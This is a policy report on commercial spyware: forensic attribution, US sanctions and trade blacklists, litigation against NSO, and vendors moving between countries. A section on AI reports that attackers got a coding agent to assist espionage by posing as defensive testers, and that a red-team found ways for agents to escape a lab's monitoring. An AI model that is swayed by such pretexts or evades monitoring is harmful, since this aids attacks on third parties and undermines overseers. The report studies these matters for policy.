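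Investigators can often name the vendor with high confidence, since a product tends to leave similar traces wherever customers use it. They are usually less sure who the customer is, because they have to infer that from the choice of targets, the location of servers and current politics. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) used logs from compromised phones to trace Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, to 36 personal phones belonging to staff of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. The researchers attributed the operations to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with only "medium confidence", as CyberScoop reported. Both countries' poor relations with Qatar made them plausible customers, but this was not forensic evidence.

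Finally, another laboratory may review the work and can catch mistakes such as a misread log. But laboratories share many of the same markers, so the reviewer can also repeat an error in them. Publishing every marker would let more people check the findings, but it would also show vendors what to remove.

None of these steps can establish whether a government broke its commitments. The Code allows some uses of spyware, and the traces on a phone don't show whether there was a warrant. Because a drug trafficker's phone and a journalist's phone may hold identical traces, investigators have to argue from who the target is. For Wassenaar, an infection suggests that a vendor supplied somebody, but only licensing records can establish whether the sale was legal. The German case against FinFisher's managers needed both the sample that researchers found and a prosecutor's powers.

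### Pegasus in Serbia

Students in Serbia have led anti-corruption protests since November 2024, when a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. In August 2026 Apple sent security warnings to people in 110 countries, according to Oslobođenje's *Najmanje 14 osoba iz civilnog društva Srbije bilo na meti špijunskog softvera* (2026). Twelve recipients contacted the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, according to Smalley's *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (2026).

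On 2 September SHARE announced that at least 14 people had been targeted with spyware, including students, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026) calls this the largest documented wave of such surveillance in the country.

About three of the 14 cases had forensic confirmation when SHARE published its findings. Citizen Lab confirmed that Pegasus had infected one student protester's phone between December 2025 and January 2026. Amnesty International, which reviewed SHARE's findings, confirmed a new form of NoviSpy, a spyware program for Android phones, in at least two cases. For the other 11 phones, investigators had Apple's warnings and were still looking for traces of spyware.

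Smalley reports that in one of the NoviSpy cases, a television network friendly to the ruling party read the victim's text messages live on air. This suggests that the messages had reached someone close to the government, which examining a phone could not have shown, but it does not identify who ran the spyware.

Two more names became public on 19 October, six days before a national election. Citizen Lab found "with high confidence" that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, in 2026. Đokić had supported the students and resisted government pressure to end their blockades. SHARE described a zero-click attack in a statement quoted in Federalna's *Novi slučajevi špijuniranja u Srbiji* (2026). The second person was Rade Bajić of the prosecutor's office for organised crime, who had worked on alleged corruption in a Belgrade property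 project linked to Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. Bajić had received a warning from Apple in August, and Citizen Lab was still analysing the phone.

The October announcement added one confirmed infection and one probable target, but The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026), which mentions the case in passing, reports that spyware was detected on both men's devices. The total is also slightly unclear. According to *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026), SHARE's October press release counts at least 15 targets in 2026, but adding two new people to the September count would make 16.

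The Associated Press's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) reports that Serbian authorities had no immediate comment and have denied being behind earlier attacks. NSO and the Serbian embassy in Washington did not reply to Smalley. NSO maintains that it sells only to government agencies, to fight serious crime and terrorism.

Citizen Lab's stated confidence covers only its findings about the phone and the spyware product. It also describes the spyware as part of "broader state repression" in Serbia, and the circumstances support that reading. If NSO sells only to governments, the operator was a government, and few governments other than Serbia's would have much interest in Serbian students and a local councillor shortly before municipal elections. But this is an inference from motive and timing, and a Serbian court with access to the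 security services' records could test it far better. SHARE says the authorities have not acted effectively on the criminal complaints already filed.

### Spyware delivered through advertisements

The other October investigation began with network records instead of a phone. Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab logs of its computers' connections from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers published their findings on 15 October 2026.

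When a web page loads, its advertising space often goes to auction. The exchange running the auction sends bidders information about the viewer, such as an internet address and an advertising ID, so they can decide what to pay. The Israeli company Discover-Tech had been bidding in these auctions as an approved buyer since 2020. Its platform, Controlium, let customers choose one person and show them a particular advertisement.

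When the advertisement appeared, it contacted Discover-Tech's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers' devices received an empty reply. A target's device received a program that ran inside the page, and then connected to a Candiru server for a further check before infection. The target did not have to click on anything. Kaňuchová (2026), in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising*, explains that the exchanges missed the attack because the malicious code never passed through them.

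*Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) separates what the researchers documented from what they inferred. The logs repeatedly contained a Discover-Tech address, followed by a Candiru checking server and then a Candiru control server. The researchers recovered a program file from one compromised Windows computer, and its built-in server addresses matched their markers for Candiru. They also compared a sample with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021.

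The researchers learned the rest because Discover-Tech had carelessly exposed Controlium's source code, its login records and nearly four billion records of bids. Without those mistakes, they could still have tied the infections to Candiru, but they would have known much less about the company in between.

Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that Candiru's spyware reached and infected Al Jazeera devices through advertisements. Citizen Lab counted at least 45 targeted devices. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) points out that this is not a count of confirmed infections. A Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli digital advertising agency used online ads to hack devices* says the spyware compromised all 45, but the safer claim is that at least 45 were targeted.

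Much larger numbers in the coverage concern advertising. Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion ad views and won about 442 million. Confiant, a New York firm that investigates malicious advertising, said the ads it tied to Candiru were a tiny fraction of Discover-Tech's volume.

Confiant published its own report on the same day and also linked the advertisements to Candiru. Because Confiant had its own view of the advertising market, its report adds more than a review of the first team's logs would. The two teams were not fully independent, since Google said it had worked with both.

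The researchers were less certain about Discover-Tech's purpose, writing that it "appears to be a front" for espionage. They also inferred which Controlium users worked for Candiru and for two other firms. The login records pointed to internet addresses in Israel, Europe and the Gulf, which narrows the search for customers but does not identify a government.

Neither Discover-Tech nor Candiru, now called Integrity Labs, answered Citizen Lab. Discover-Tech did not answer Reuters either, and Reuters could not reach Candiru's owners. In early October, Google and the trade body IAB Europe removed Discover-Tech from their lists of approved vendors, where it had been for almost six years. Kaňuchová notes that admission to the lists depended mainly on what companies declared about themselves. One of Discover-Tech's directors until 2025 had co-founded Circles, the surveillance firm whose exports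 Bulgaria licensed. Anyone checking public company records might have had questions about Discover-Tech years before investigators examined any logs.

### Evidence from courts and prosecutors

Courts can demand documents and testimony that no vendor would give to Citizen Lab. WhatsApp sued NSO in the United States in 2019, after an attack through its service on about 1,400 devices, and later won a judgment and damages. In filings made public in November 2024, it used sworn testimony from NSO employees to argue that NSO operates much of the spyware itself. According to WhatsApp, the customer enters a phone number and NSO's system carries out the remaining steps. WhatsApp also told the court that NSO had kept using WhatsApp to deliver Pegasus after the lawsuit began.

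Those claims concern a vendor's internal operations, and investigators can learn almost nothing about these from an infected phone. NSO disputed the claims. In a 2024 statement quoted again by Starks (2026) in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, a spokesperson said that the system was "operated solely by our clients" and that neither NSO nor its employees had access to the intelligence it gathered. The two accounts conflict about who operates Pegasus, but less about access to data, because a company can run the system that installs spyware without reading the data the spyware collects.

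In April 2024, after a change of government, Polish prosecutors opened an investigation into the previous government's alleged use of Pegasus against nearly 600 people between November 2017 and December 2022. In October 2026 they reported that data gathered with Pegasus had left the country over an anonymising network that "was managed by the system's manufacturer". The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, the agency that ran the system, did not control this network. The bureau also lacked access to some components, so it could not verify for itself how the system collected, sent and stored data.

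On 1 December the prosecutors said they had charged nine people. According to The Hacker News, the nine include former heads of the bureau, two intelligence services and the police. In February prosecutors had charged Maciej Materka, a former head of military counterintelligence, with abuse of power for approving the use of Pegasus. Materka denied the accusations and said it was the duty of the agency's head to give officers the best tools.

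Donald Tusk, the prime minister, made a stronger claim about NSO on 2 December, writing that Pegasus's Israeli owner "had full access to the information collected in this way". NSO did not respond to requests for comment that day or the next, and its position remains its 2024 denial.

The prosecutors' published wording supports part of Tusk's claim. If NSO managed the network, it at least handled the data and could probably see when a customer was active. Whether its staff could read the messages depends on who held any encryption keys. Tusk may know more than the prosecutors have published, but he is also an alleged victim and a political opponent of the people charged. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay systems and monitoring its customers' systems. This fits the prosecutors' description. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that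 another vendor, Intellexa, could log in remotely to customers' systems.

The dispute matters for the Pall Mall Industry Guidelines, which expect vendors to watch for misuse. Vendors cannot do this well unless they can see how customers use their products. But a vendor with that access would find it harder to deny knowing about an abuse, and its government customers would have to accept that a foreign company can see their investigations.

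Evidence from legal proceedings is slow to emerge. The filings in WhatsApp's lawsuit became public five years after it sued, and Poland's investigation began more than a year after the surveillance ended. Such evidence also depends on politics, because governments rarely prosecute their own spy chiefs. Polish prosecutors acted once the people responsible had lost power.

### What forensic work misses

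The Polish figure gives some idea of how many targets a phone-by-phone search can miss. An official inquiry in Poland identified nearly 600 alleged targets, while phone checks in Serbia found about 15, mostly people who had received a warning and acted on it. Serbia's real total may be close to 15 or many times higher, and it cannot be estimated from these checks.

Some targets of spyware are more likely to come forward than others. A student activist in Belgrade knows where to take an Apple warning, because SHARE has handled such cases for years. Apple warned people in 110 countries, and many of them probably had no such group nearby or thought it safer to keep quiet. Some probably mistook the warning for a scam. Android users do not get Apple's warnings. The pattern of known abuse therefore partly reflects where investigators work, and a country may have no known cases because it has no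 spyware or because no one is looking for it.

A rule can restrict hacking tools at four points, and forensic work mainly reveals one of them, use. It can also reveal a transfer indirectly, as when an Israeli company's product turned up in Serbia. It does not reveal that a vendor is developing an exploit or that an intelligence service is stockpiling unreported flaws, because an exploit leaves no trace on a target's phone until someone uses it. Researchers discovered the flaw behind the 2020 attacks on Al Jazeera because customers had used it.

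The work also relies on goodwill. Apple's warnings started the Serbian investigation, but no agreement obliges Apple to send them. Al Jazeera chose to hand over its logs and to be named. Citizen Lab and Amnesty depend at least partly on donations, so if a large funder withdrew, scrutiny of every vendor could fall at once. Neither group can compel a reply, and the accused gave none in either October case.

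### What would play this part for AI

For an AI model, the same four points are training it, keeping it, passing it to others and using it in attacks. Companies that run models on their own servers have better evidence of use than Apple does, because they can read the requests. In November 2025, Anthropic described one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They got the model to help partly by telling it that they were doing defensive security tests.

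A provider can use its records to connect an account, a request and a target within days, without waiting for a victim to come forward. It can also detect one kind of transfer, distillation, in which someone trains another model on its model's answers. But outsiders cannot check these findings the way Amnesty checked SHARE's unless the company gives them the records, which may contain customers' private work. The company is also reporting on the misuse of its own product, so it may prefer to say little.

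Providers have no record of what people do with a downloaded model, so Z.ai would have no record if someone repeated the Firefox experiment on a private copy of GLM-5.3. The evidence would have to come from incident responders, who investigate break-ins afterwards. They can find the exploit and the intruder's commands, but it will often be hard to tell whether a model wrote them, and harder still to tell which model. Spyware investigators recognise Pegasus because many customers use the same product, but a model can write different code for every attack, so there may be no stable set of traces to match. Responders would have more evidence if the attacker made a mistake, such as leaving a model's instructions on the victim's machine.

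Neither source would reveal that a laboratory was training a more dangerous model. Detecting that would take someone inside the laboratory. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

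OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An earlier exercise shows some of what such access can uncover. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reports several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Examining a victim's computer could not have revealed that gap. The researchers tested OpenAI's safeguards,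 not its compliance with a limit on cyber capability, but verifying such a limit would require similar access to training.

| Source of evidence | Development | Possession | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining devices for spyware | No | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| An AI provider's records | No | No | Attempts to copy a model through its answers | Yes, on its own servers |
| Incident responders | No | No | Rarely | Yes, though often not which model |
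| Evaluators inside a laboratory | Yes, within their access | Yes, including unreleased models | Possibly, if they can see who receives the weights | The laboratory's own use only |

The comparison with bank examiners makes these evaluations look somewhat stronger than they are. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot choose to end their examinations, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and set the terms. Evaluators also see only what the company shows them. They could miss a model trained in a data centre they did not know about, so a serious check would have to include records of how the company uses its computing power.

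An international limit would raise a further problem of trust. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty work for an organisation made up of its member states, whereas METR is an American nonprofit. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept METR's word that American laboratories were respecting a limit, and the American government would be no more likely to trust a Chinese evaluator at Z.ai. Each side would probably want its own people, or people from an international body, inside the other's laboratories, where they would also be well placed to steal the technology. Giving evaluators access to private companies would still leave out military and intelligence agencies, which may train or adapt their own models.

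## Imposing costs on vendors and buyers

Only a spyware vendor's own government can cancel its export licence, but other governments can cut off its supplies, refuse to buy its product and bar their banks from doing business with it. The United States has done all three since 2021, and WhatsApp has separately sued NSO Group. None of this required a treaty or the consent of Israel, where NSO is based.

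### The trade blacklist

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that both had supplied spyware to foreign governments. Anyone sending the two companies an item covered by American export law now needs a licence. The bureau allowed no exceptions and told officials to start from a presumption of refusal. In July 2023 the department added four companies from the Intellexa group, which makes the Predator spyware.

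The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, so NSO can still sell Pegasus to a foreign police force. The damage is indirect, because a spyware company needs computers, software and test phones, many of them American, and a supplier that expects to be refused an export license may drop the customer. Banks and investors may also avoid a blacklisted company, even though the list doesn't forbid them to deal with it.

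*Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026) describes a "severe financial decline" at NSO after the listing but gives no figures. Other evidence supports this. NSO laid off about 100 of its roughly 700 staff in August 2022, and its chief executive testified in 2025 that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. The blacklist was probably not the only cause. Journalists had exposed abuses of Pegasus a few months before the listing, and Israel reportedly tightened its export rules in the month of the listing.

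The companies' lobbying is further evidence that the listing hurts them. Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* puts NSO's US lobbying fees at $7.6 million or more between 2020 and 2024, though some of that spending came before the listing. Candiru hired a Washington law firm specifically to get off the list, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*.

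According to the Federal Register (2021), the committee that manages the list adds names by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. Each department on the committee can therefore block a removal, but the departments all answer to the same president.

NSO has therefore tried to get closer to President Donald Trump. In late 2025 it said American investors had acquired it, and soon afterwards David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. Friedman has pledged to use those ties to win American police forces as customers. Lee's office treats the acquisition as complete, but Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) found the company's ownership unclear in May. NSO was still on the blacklist in June, and no removal has become public since.

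### The order on federal purchases

In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. The FBI had tested the spyware Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and the Drug Enforcement Administration reportedly used Graphite, a rival product from the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions.

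The order gives vendors that want American contracts a reason to turn away customers likely to embarrass them. This incentive is more precise than the blacklist's, because it applies before a vendor has done anything wrong and still lets it profit if it behaves well. But officials have to decide what counts as a significant risk, and they may want the product themselves.

Paragon's dealings with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) show how much depends on those officials. ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, but the Biden administration soon suspended it to check whether it complied with the order. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the contract go ahead, although WhatsApp had reported earlier that year that Paragon's spyware had targeted more than 90 of its users. By then AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, had bought Paragon and merged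 it with REDLattice.

Procurement records show that ICE closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. But on 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that ICE's investigators had approval to use spyware. Lyons did not name the tool but wrote that the agency "complies with all requirements" in Biden's order. A spokesperson for ICE's parent department said that it had not entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc. The statement does not rule out a purchase from the merged company or through a reseller, though Michigan Public found no contract with REDLattice.

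The order therefore still appears to be in force, and ICE says it both obeys the order and uses spyware. Both can be true because the order never banned all spyware. Outsiders can't check whether ICE's tool passes the test without knowing which tool it is.

### Financial sanctions and visa bans

US Treasury sanctions go much further than the Entity List because they cover money as well as goods. The Treasury first used them against a spyware group in March 2024, when it sanctioned Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, the offshoring specialist Sara Hamou and five companies (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024, *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium*). In September it added five more people and another company, the Aliada Group, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*.

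The sanctions freeze any property these people and companies have in the United States or in American hands, and prohibit Americans from paying them or accepting payment from them. The same restrictions apply automatically to any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least half. A foreign bank that deals with sanctioned parties risks being sanctioned itself. Since many international payments pass through American banks, a vendor can have trouble getting paid even when neither it nor its customer is American.

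In February 2024 the State Department also announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. In April it applied the policy to 13 people who had developed or sold spyware or were close relatives of those who had. A ban may matter a great deal to an executive with business or family in the United States, but the department didn't publish the names, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the bans changed what any of the 13 did.

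In December 2025, Google's security researchers wrote that Intellexa had "adapted, evaded restrictions" and was still selling, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026). The next day, Amnesty International and its partners reported that governments were still using Predator against activists and journalists.

On 30 December 2025, less than four weeks after Google's report, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people. One was Hamou, and CyberScoop identifies the others as Merom Harpaz, an alleged manager, and Andrea Gambazzi, the alleged owner of two Intellexa companies. The notice gave no reason, but an official explanation described the removals as a normal administrative response to a petition for reconsideration.

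The Treasury has not published evidence that the three people it removed from the sanctions list had left the business. The removals could still be justified, because the Treasury said when it imposed the sanctions that their ultimate goal was to change behaviour, and that requires lifting them once people have changed. Five Democratic senators asked for a briefing by 27 February 2026, after an earlier bipartisan request from committee staff had produced none. That same month, a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with Predator abuses.

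Four people and six companies apparently remain under sanctions. They include the two companies that Gambazzi allegedly owned, which the Treasury had sanctioned separately. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) therefore calls the decision a partial reversal.

### WhatsApp against NSO

In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages and $444,719 in compensation for a 2019 attack on about 1,400 devices. The award appeared at the time to be the largest penalty any spyware vendor had faced. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to about $4 million that October. NSO then owed about $4.4 million in total, which is less than it has spent on lobbying in Washington. The reduction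 lowered the penalty from about $120,000 per device to roughly $3,200.

The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. This could cost the company far more than the damages, because WhatsApp is on so many phones that losing it as a way in makes Pegasus less useful to customers. But the injunction doesn't stop NSO from attacking phones through other apps, and it doesn't bind other vendors.

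WhatsApp has since found the injunction hard to enforce. In June 2026 its parent company, Meta, said WhatsApp had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO, and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The evidence came from one Meta engineer, who found 23 new accounts with technical traits that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how, because vendors could use the explanation to avoid detection.

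Hamilton refused the request in October, ruling that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it disclosed and had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Natalia Krapiva of Access Now replied that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

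Krapiva is right that the ruling puts companies in a difficult position, but a court can hardly punish NSO based on a match that NSO cannot contest. A plaintiff in a contempt case has to meet a stricter standard than a forensic laboratory, which can keep some of its markers secret and still persuade the public.

### What was in force in December 2026

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Entity List entries for NSO, Candiru and four Intellexa companies | No removal made public |
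| Order on federal purchases of spyware | Apparently in force, though ICE says its own use of spyware complies |
| Visa bans | Names secret, so the current position is unknown |
| Financial sanctions on Intellexa | Lifted for three people; four people and six companies apparently still covered |
| WhatsApp injunction | Still in force at the October ruling; NSO was appealing in May |
| WhatsApp damages | Reduced from about $168 million in total to $4.4 million |

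### Effects on one firm and on the market

NSO is probably smaller and poorer than it would have been without these measures, but they did not end the use of its product. In the Serbian case that Citizen Lab investigated, someone was still using Pegasus in 2026, more than four years after the blacklisting. Candiru, now called Integrity Labs, was blacklisted at the same time, yet Citizen Lab concluded from the 2024 and 2025 advertising logs that Candiru's spyware had infected devices at Al Jazeera.

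The wider market seems to have grown, since the British estimate of how many countries have bought such tools rose by about a quarter between 2023 and 2026. Part of that increase may reflect better intelligence, and the number might have risen faster without American pressure. A customer who loses confidence in one vendor can buy from another, so NSO's losses are poor evidence that governments are doing less hacking.

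Some American investment in spyware vendors has continued. The Biden White House warned American companies against acquiring NSO, yet AE Industrial bought Paragon in late 2024, and NSO says it has American owners too. The purchasing order may have worked roughly as intended, by making it valuable for vendors to be acceptable to the US government. The measures may instead have moved part of the industry into American hands without making it more careful. The reported use of Paragon's spyware against journalists and activists in Italy supports the second interpretation, though those cases involve only one vendor and don't show how often its other customers abused the spyware.

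The governments that misused the tools have mostly escaped these penalties. When their officials have faced consequences, they have usually faced them in their own countries. Greece's government dismissed the head of its intelligence service after the Predator scandal, and Polish prosecutors have charged nine people over Pegasus. Victims can sometimes sue. Eight people in Greece are seeking €1 million each from Intellexa and individuals they believe are linked to it, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

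Foreign governments have less to fear from Washington than vendors do. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the United States eased its export rules for the government of the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Citizen Lab had tentatively linked that government to the 2020 Pegasus attacks. The United States loses little by penalising a small foreign company, but it would lose sales and diplomatic help if it penalised a partner in the Gulf.

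### Levers over AI developers

The United States could impose these measures without negotiating because it is a large buyer and American banks handle much of the world's business. It also needed nobody's agreement to relax them. An international limit on AI cyber capability could use similar pressure, but it would affect AI developers differently.

Public procurement probably gives governments less leverage over AI developers than over spyware vendors, because spyware vendors sell mainly to governments while AI developers have a huge private market. Governments can also use their purchasing power to demand fewer limits. The Trump administration, for example, blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

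Controls on chips put the most pressure on vendors and buyers. A small team can write an exploit on ordinary computers, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), adds controls on advanced chips and on certain foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the department's first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

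The rule therefore also affects cloud services. A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country, and a cloud company can end a rental much faster than a government can recover hardware. Ending a rental is useful against a developer that is still training a model, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights once the developer has published them.

A company can still make progress under a strict trade ban. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing may have slowed the company down or raised its costs, but 19 months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities.

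The US government does not always add companies to the Entity List when its own officials recommend it. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The administration has also suspended a rule that would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) continues that suspension until 10 January 2027. Unlike Treasury sanctions, a listing will not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries until the rule takes effect.

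Restricting access to capital could put strong pressure on developers that need outside money to pay for chips and electricity. Sanctions like those on Intellexa would cut a developer off from American investors and many foreign banks. They would hurt a Chinese company less if it could raise money at home, and the United States would be reluctant to use them against its own leading companies.

That reluctance is a serious problem for an international limit. The United States could punish a foreign developer that broke the rules by cutting off its access to chips and finance, but other governments have no comparable way to punish an American one. China would have little reason to accept a limit whose penalties fell mostly on foreign developers and rarely on American ones.

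Some of these measures are also harder to restore than to withdraw. The Treasury could put Hamou back on its sanctions list in a day. But if the United Arab Emirates imports advanced chips under the relaxed rules, a later administration can stop further shipments, but the chips already delivered will keep working.

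## Preventing firms from moving to permissive countries

A government can penalise a firm only while it can reach the firm, and a spyware vendor can move abroad fairly easily because it depends mostly on skilled staff, code and contacts with the officials who buy its product. If enough vendors leave, a rule that only some countries adopt will change where companies make hacking tools without reducing how many they make.

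### How a vendor gets around a national rule

If the Italian vendor from the earlier example can no longer get licences for the customers it wants, its engineers could move abroad and start again at a new company. Italy can require a licence for the code and design documents they take with them, but it can hardly stop them from writing new code and documents.

A firm could also keep its engineers in Italy and sell through a subsidiary elsewhere. This is simple inside the EU, because companies can generally send dual-use software to another member state without a licence. The subsidiary then applies to its own government to export the product. Messieh reports that Quadream, an Israeli vendor, set up a sister company in Cyprus in 2017 and later told a court that the sister company's "sole purpose" was promoting Quadream's products within the EU.

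A vendor that uses resellers doesn't have to move. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identifies ten companies in Mexico that resold or brokered spyware. Mexican government documents show that NSO Group's Pegasus reached state agencies through such companies, apparently under contracts that hid both the product and its maker. As early as 2012, the Italian firm RCS helped sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found that intermediaries had enabled some sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

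Changing a company's name is even easier. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years without changing its corporate structure. The parent company of Appin, an Indian hacking firm, became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms. A new name can fool a bank clerk or an investor doing a quick search, but it is less likely to fool a careful regulator. When the United States blacklisted Candiru in 2021, it also listed the company's earlier names.

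A vendor can also change owners. Graham and colleagues report that the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru in early 2025, even though Candiru was still on the US trade blacklist.

Finally, people can leave a firm and start another. Former NSO employees helped found two other Israeli vendors, Interionet in 2015 and Quadream in 2016. Messieh found that founders of vendors and suppliers had been involved in 2.2 companies on average. Starting several companies is normal in a technology industry and need not be an attempt to escape regulation, but it means that closing one company may achieve little.

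### Hacking Team and Intellexa

Hacking Team stayed in Italy even though it had a strong reason to leave after the economy ministry revoked its global export authorisation in 2016. A possible spin-off called Grey Heron appeared in 2017 and 2018, and a Hacking Team representative announced it at a conference in Britain. In 2019 a Swiss-based investor, InTheCyber, bought Hacking Team and renamed it Memento Labs. Messieh cites a 2023 report in the trade publication Intelligence Online that Memento was trying to return to the United Arab Emirates through a local distributor. Memento remained an Italian firm and advertised its products as made in Italy.

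Intellexa, the maker of Predator, spread its business across several countries. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli officer, formed the group in 2018. The US Treasury's sanctions notice of March 2024 describes five of its companies:

| Company | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Developed Predator at first |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Took over Predator's development |
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Developed software and exported surveillance tools |
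| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resold technology and held assets |
| Thalestris | Ireland | Held the rights to distribute Predator and owned Intellexa S.A. |

With this structure, no single licensing office could see the whole business. Greek officials could review the Greek company's exports but had no authority over the programmers in North Macedonia, which is outside the EU. American sanctions could cover companies in several countries at once, but in September 2024 Messieh listed five other Intellexa companies that the United States had not sanctioned, four in Israel and one in the British Virgin Islands.

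A European Parliament inquiry concluded that the Greek government had helped Intellexa's Predator spyware reach Sudan, where a militia later abused it. Greece applies the same control list as every other EU member, so Intellexa's advantage there came from how officials used their discretion.

### How the Atlantic Council mapped the market

Intellexa and Hacking Team are famous cases, so they may not be typical. The Atlantic Council's 2024 study, which Messieh co-wrote, tried to cover more of the market. It started with vendors that Amnesty, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment or journalists had already exposed, then searched company registries and business databases for owners, investors, suppliers and related firms. It included a vendor if the company advertised spyware, if the press or civil society researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that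 it sold spyware. Every entry needed at least two public sources.

This search produced 435 entities in 42 countries, covering 1992 to 2023. Graham and colleagues extended the data to 2024 and added 130 more.

| Kind of entity | 2024 edition | Added in 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 49 | 4 |
| Subsidiaries | 36 | 7 |
| Suppliers, such as exploit sellers | 20 | 10 |
| Partners, including resellers | 24 | 18 |
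| Holding companies | 32 | 2 |
| Investors | 95 | 34 |
| Individuals | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 435 | 130 |

Most of the entities are therefore people and investors, and the 49 vendors include some local branches that the researchers counted separately from the parent company. The 2025 edition has 561 entities in 46 countries, slightly fewer than the sum of the two columns because the researchers also removed some earlier entries.

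The count rose from 435 to 561 in a year, but only 43 of the 130 additions were established in 2024. Most of the others already existed, and the researchers had missed them or had not yet connected them to spyware, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew by more than a quarter.

In the 2024 edition, vendors in Israel and the entities connected with them made up 43.9 per cent of the total, the Italian cluster 13.6 per cent and the Indian cluster 7.8 per cent. Messieh warns that the Israeli share was larger in early versions because the best-known vendors were Israeli, so publicity probably still affects the figures.

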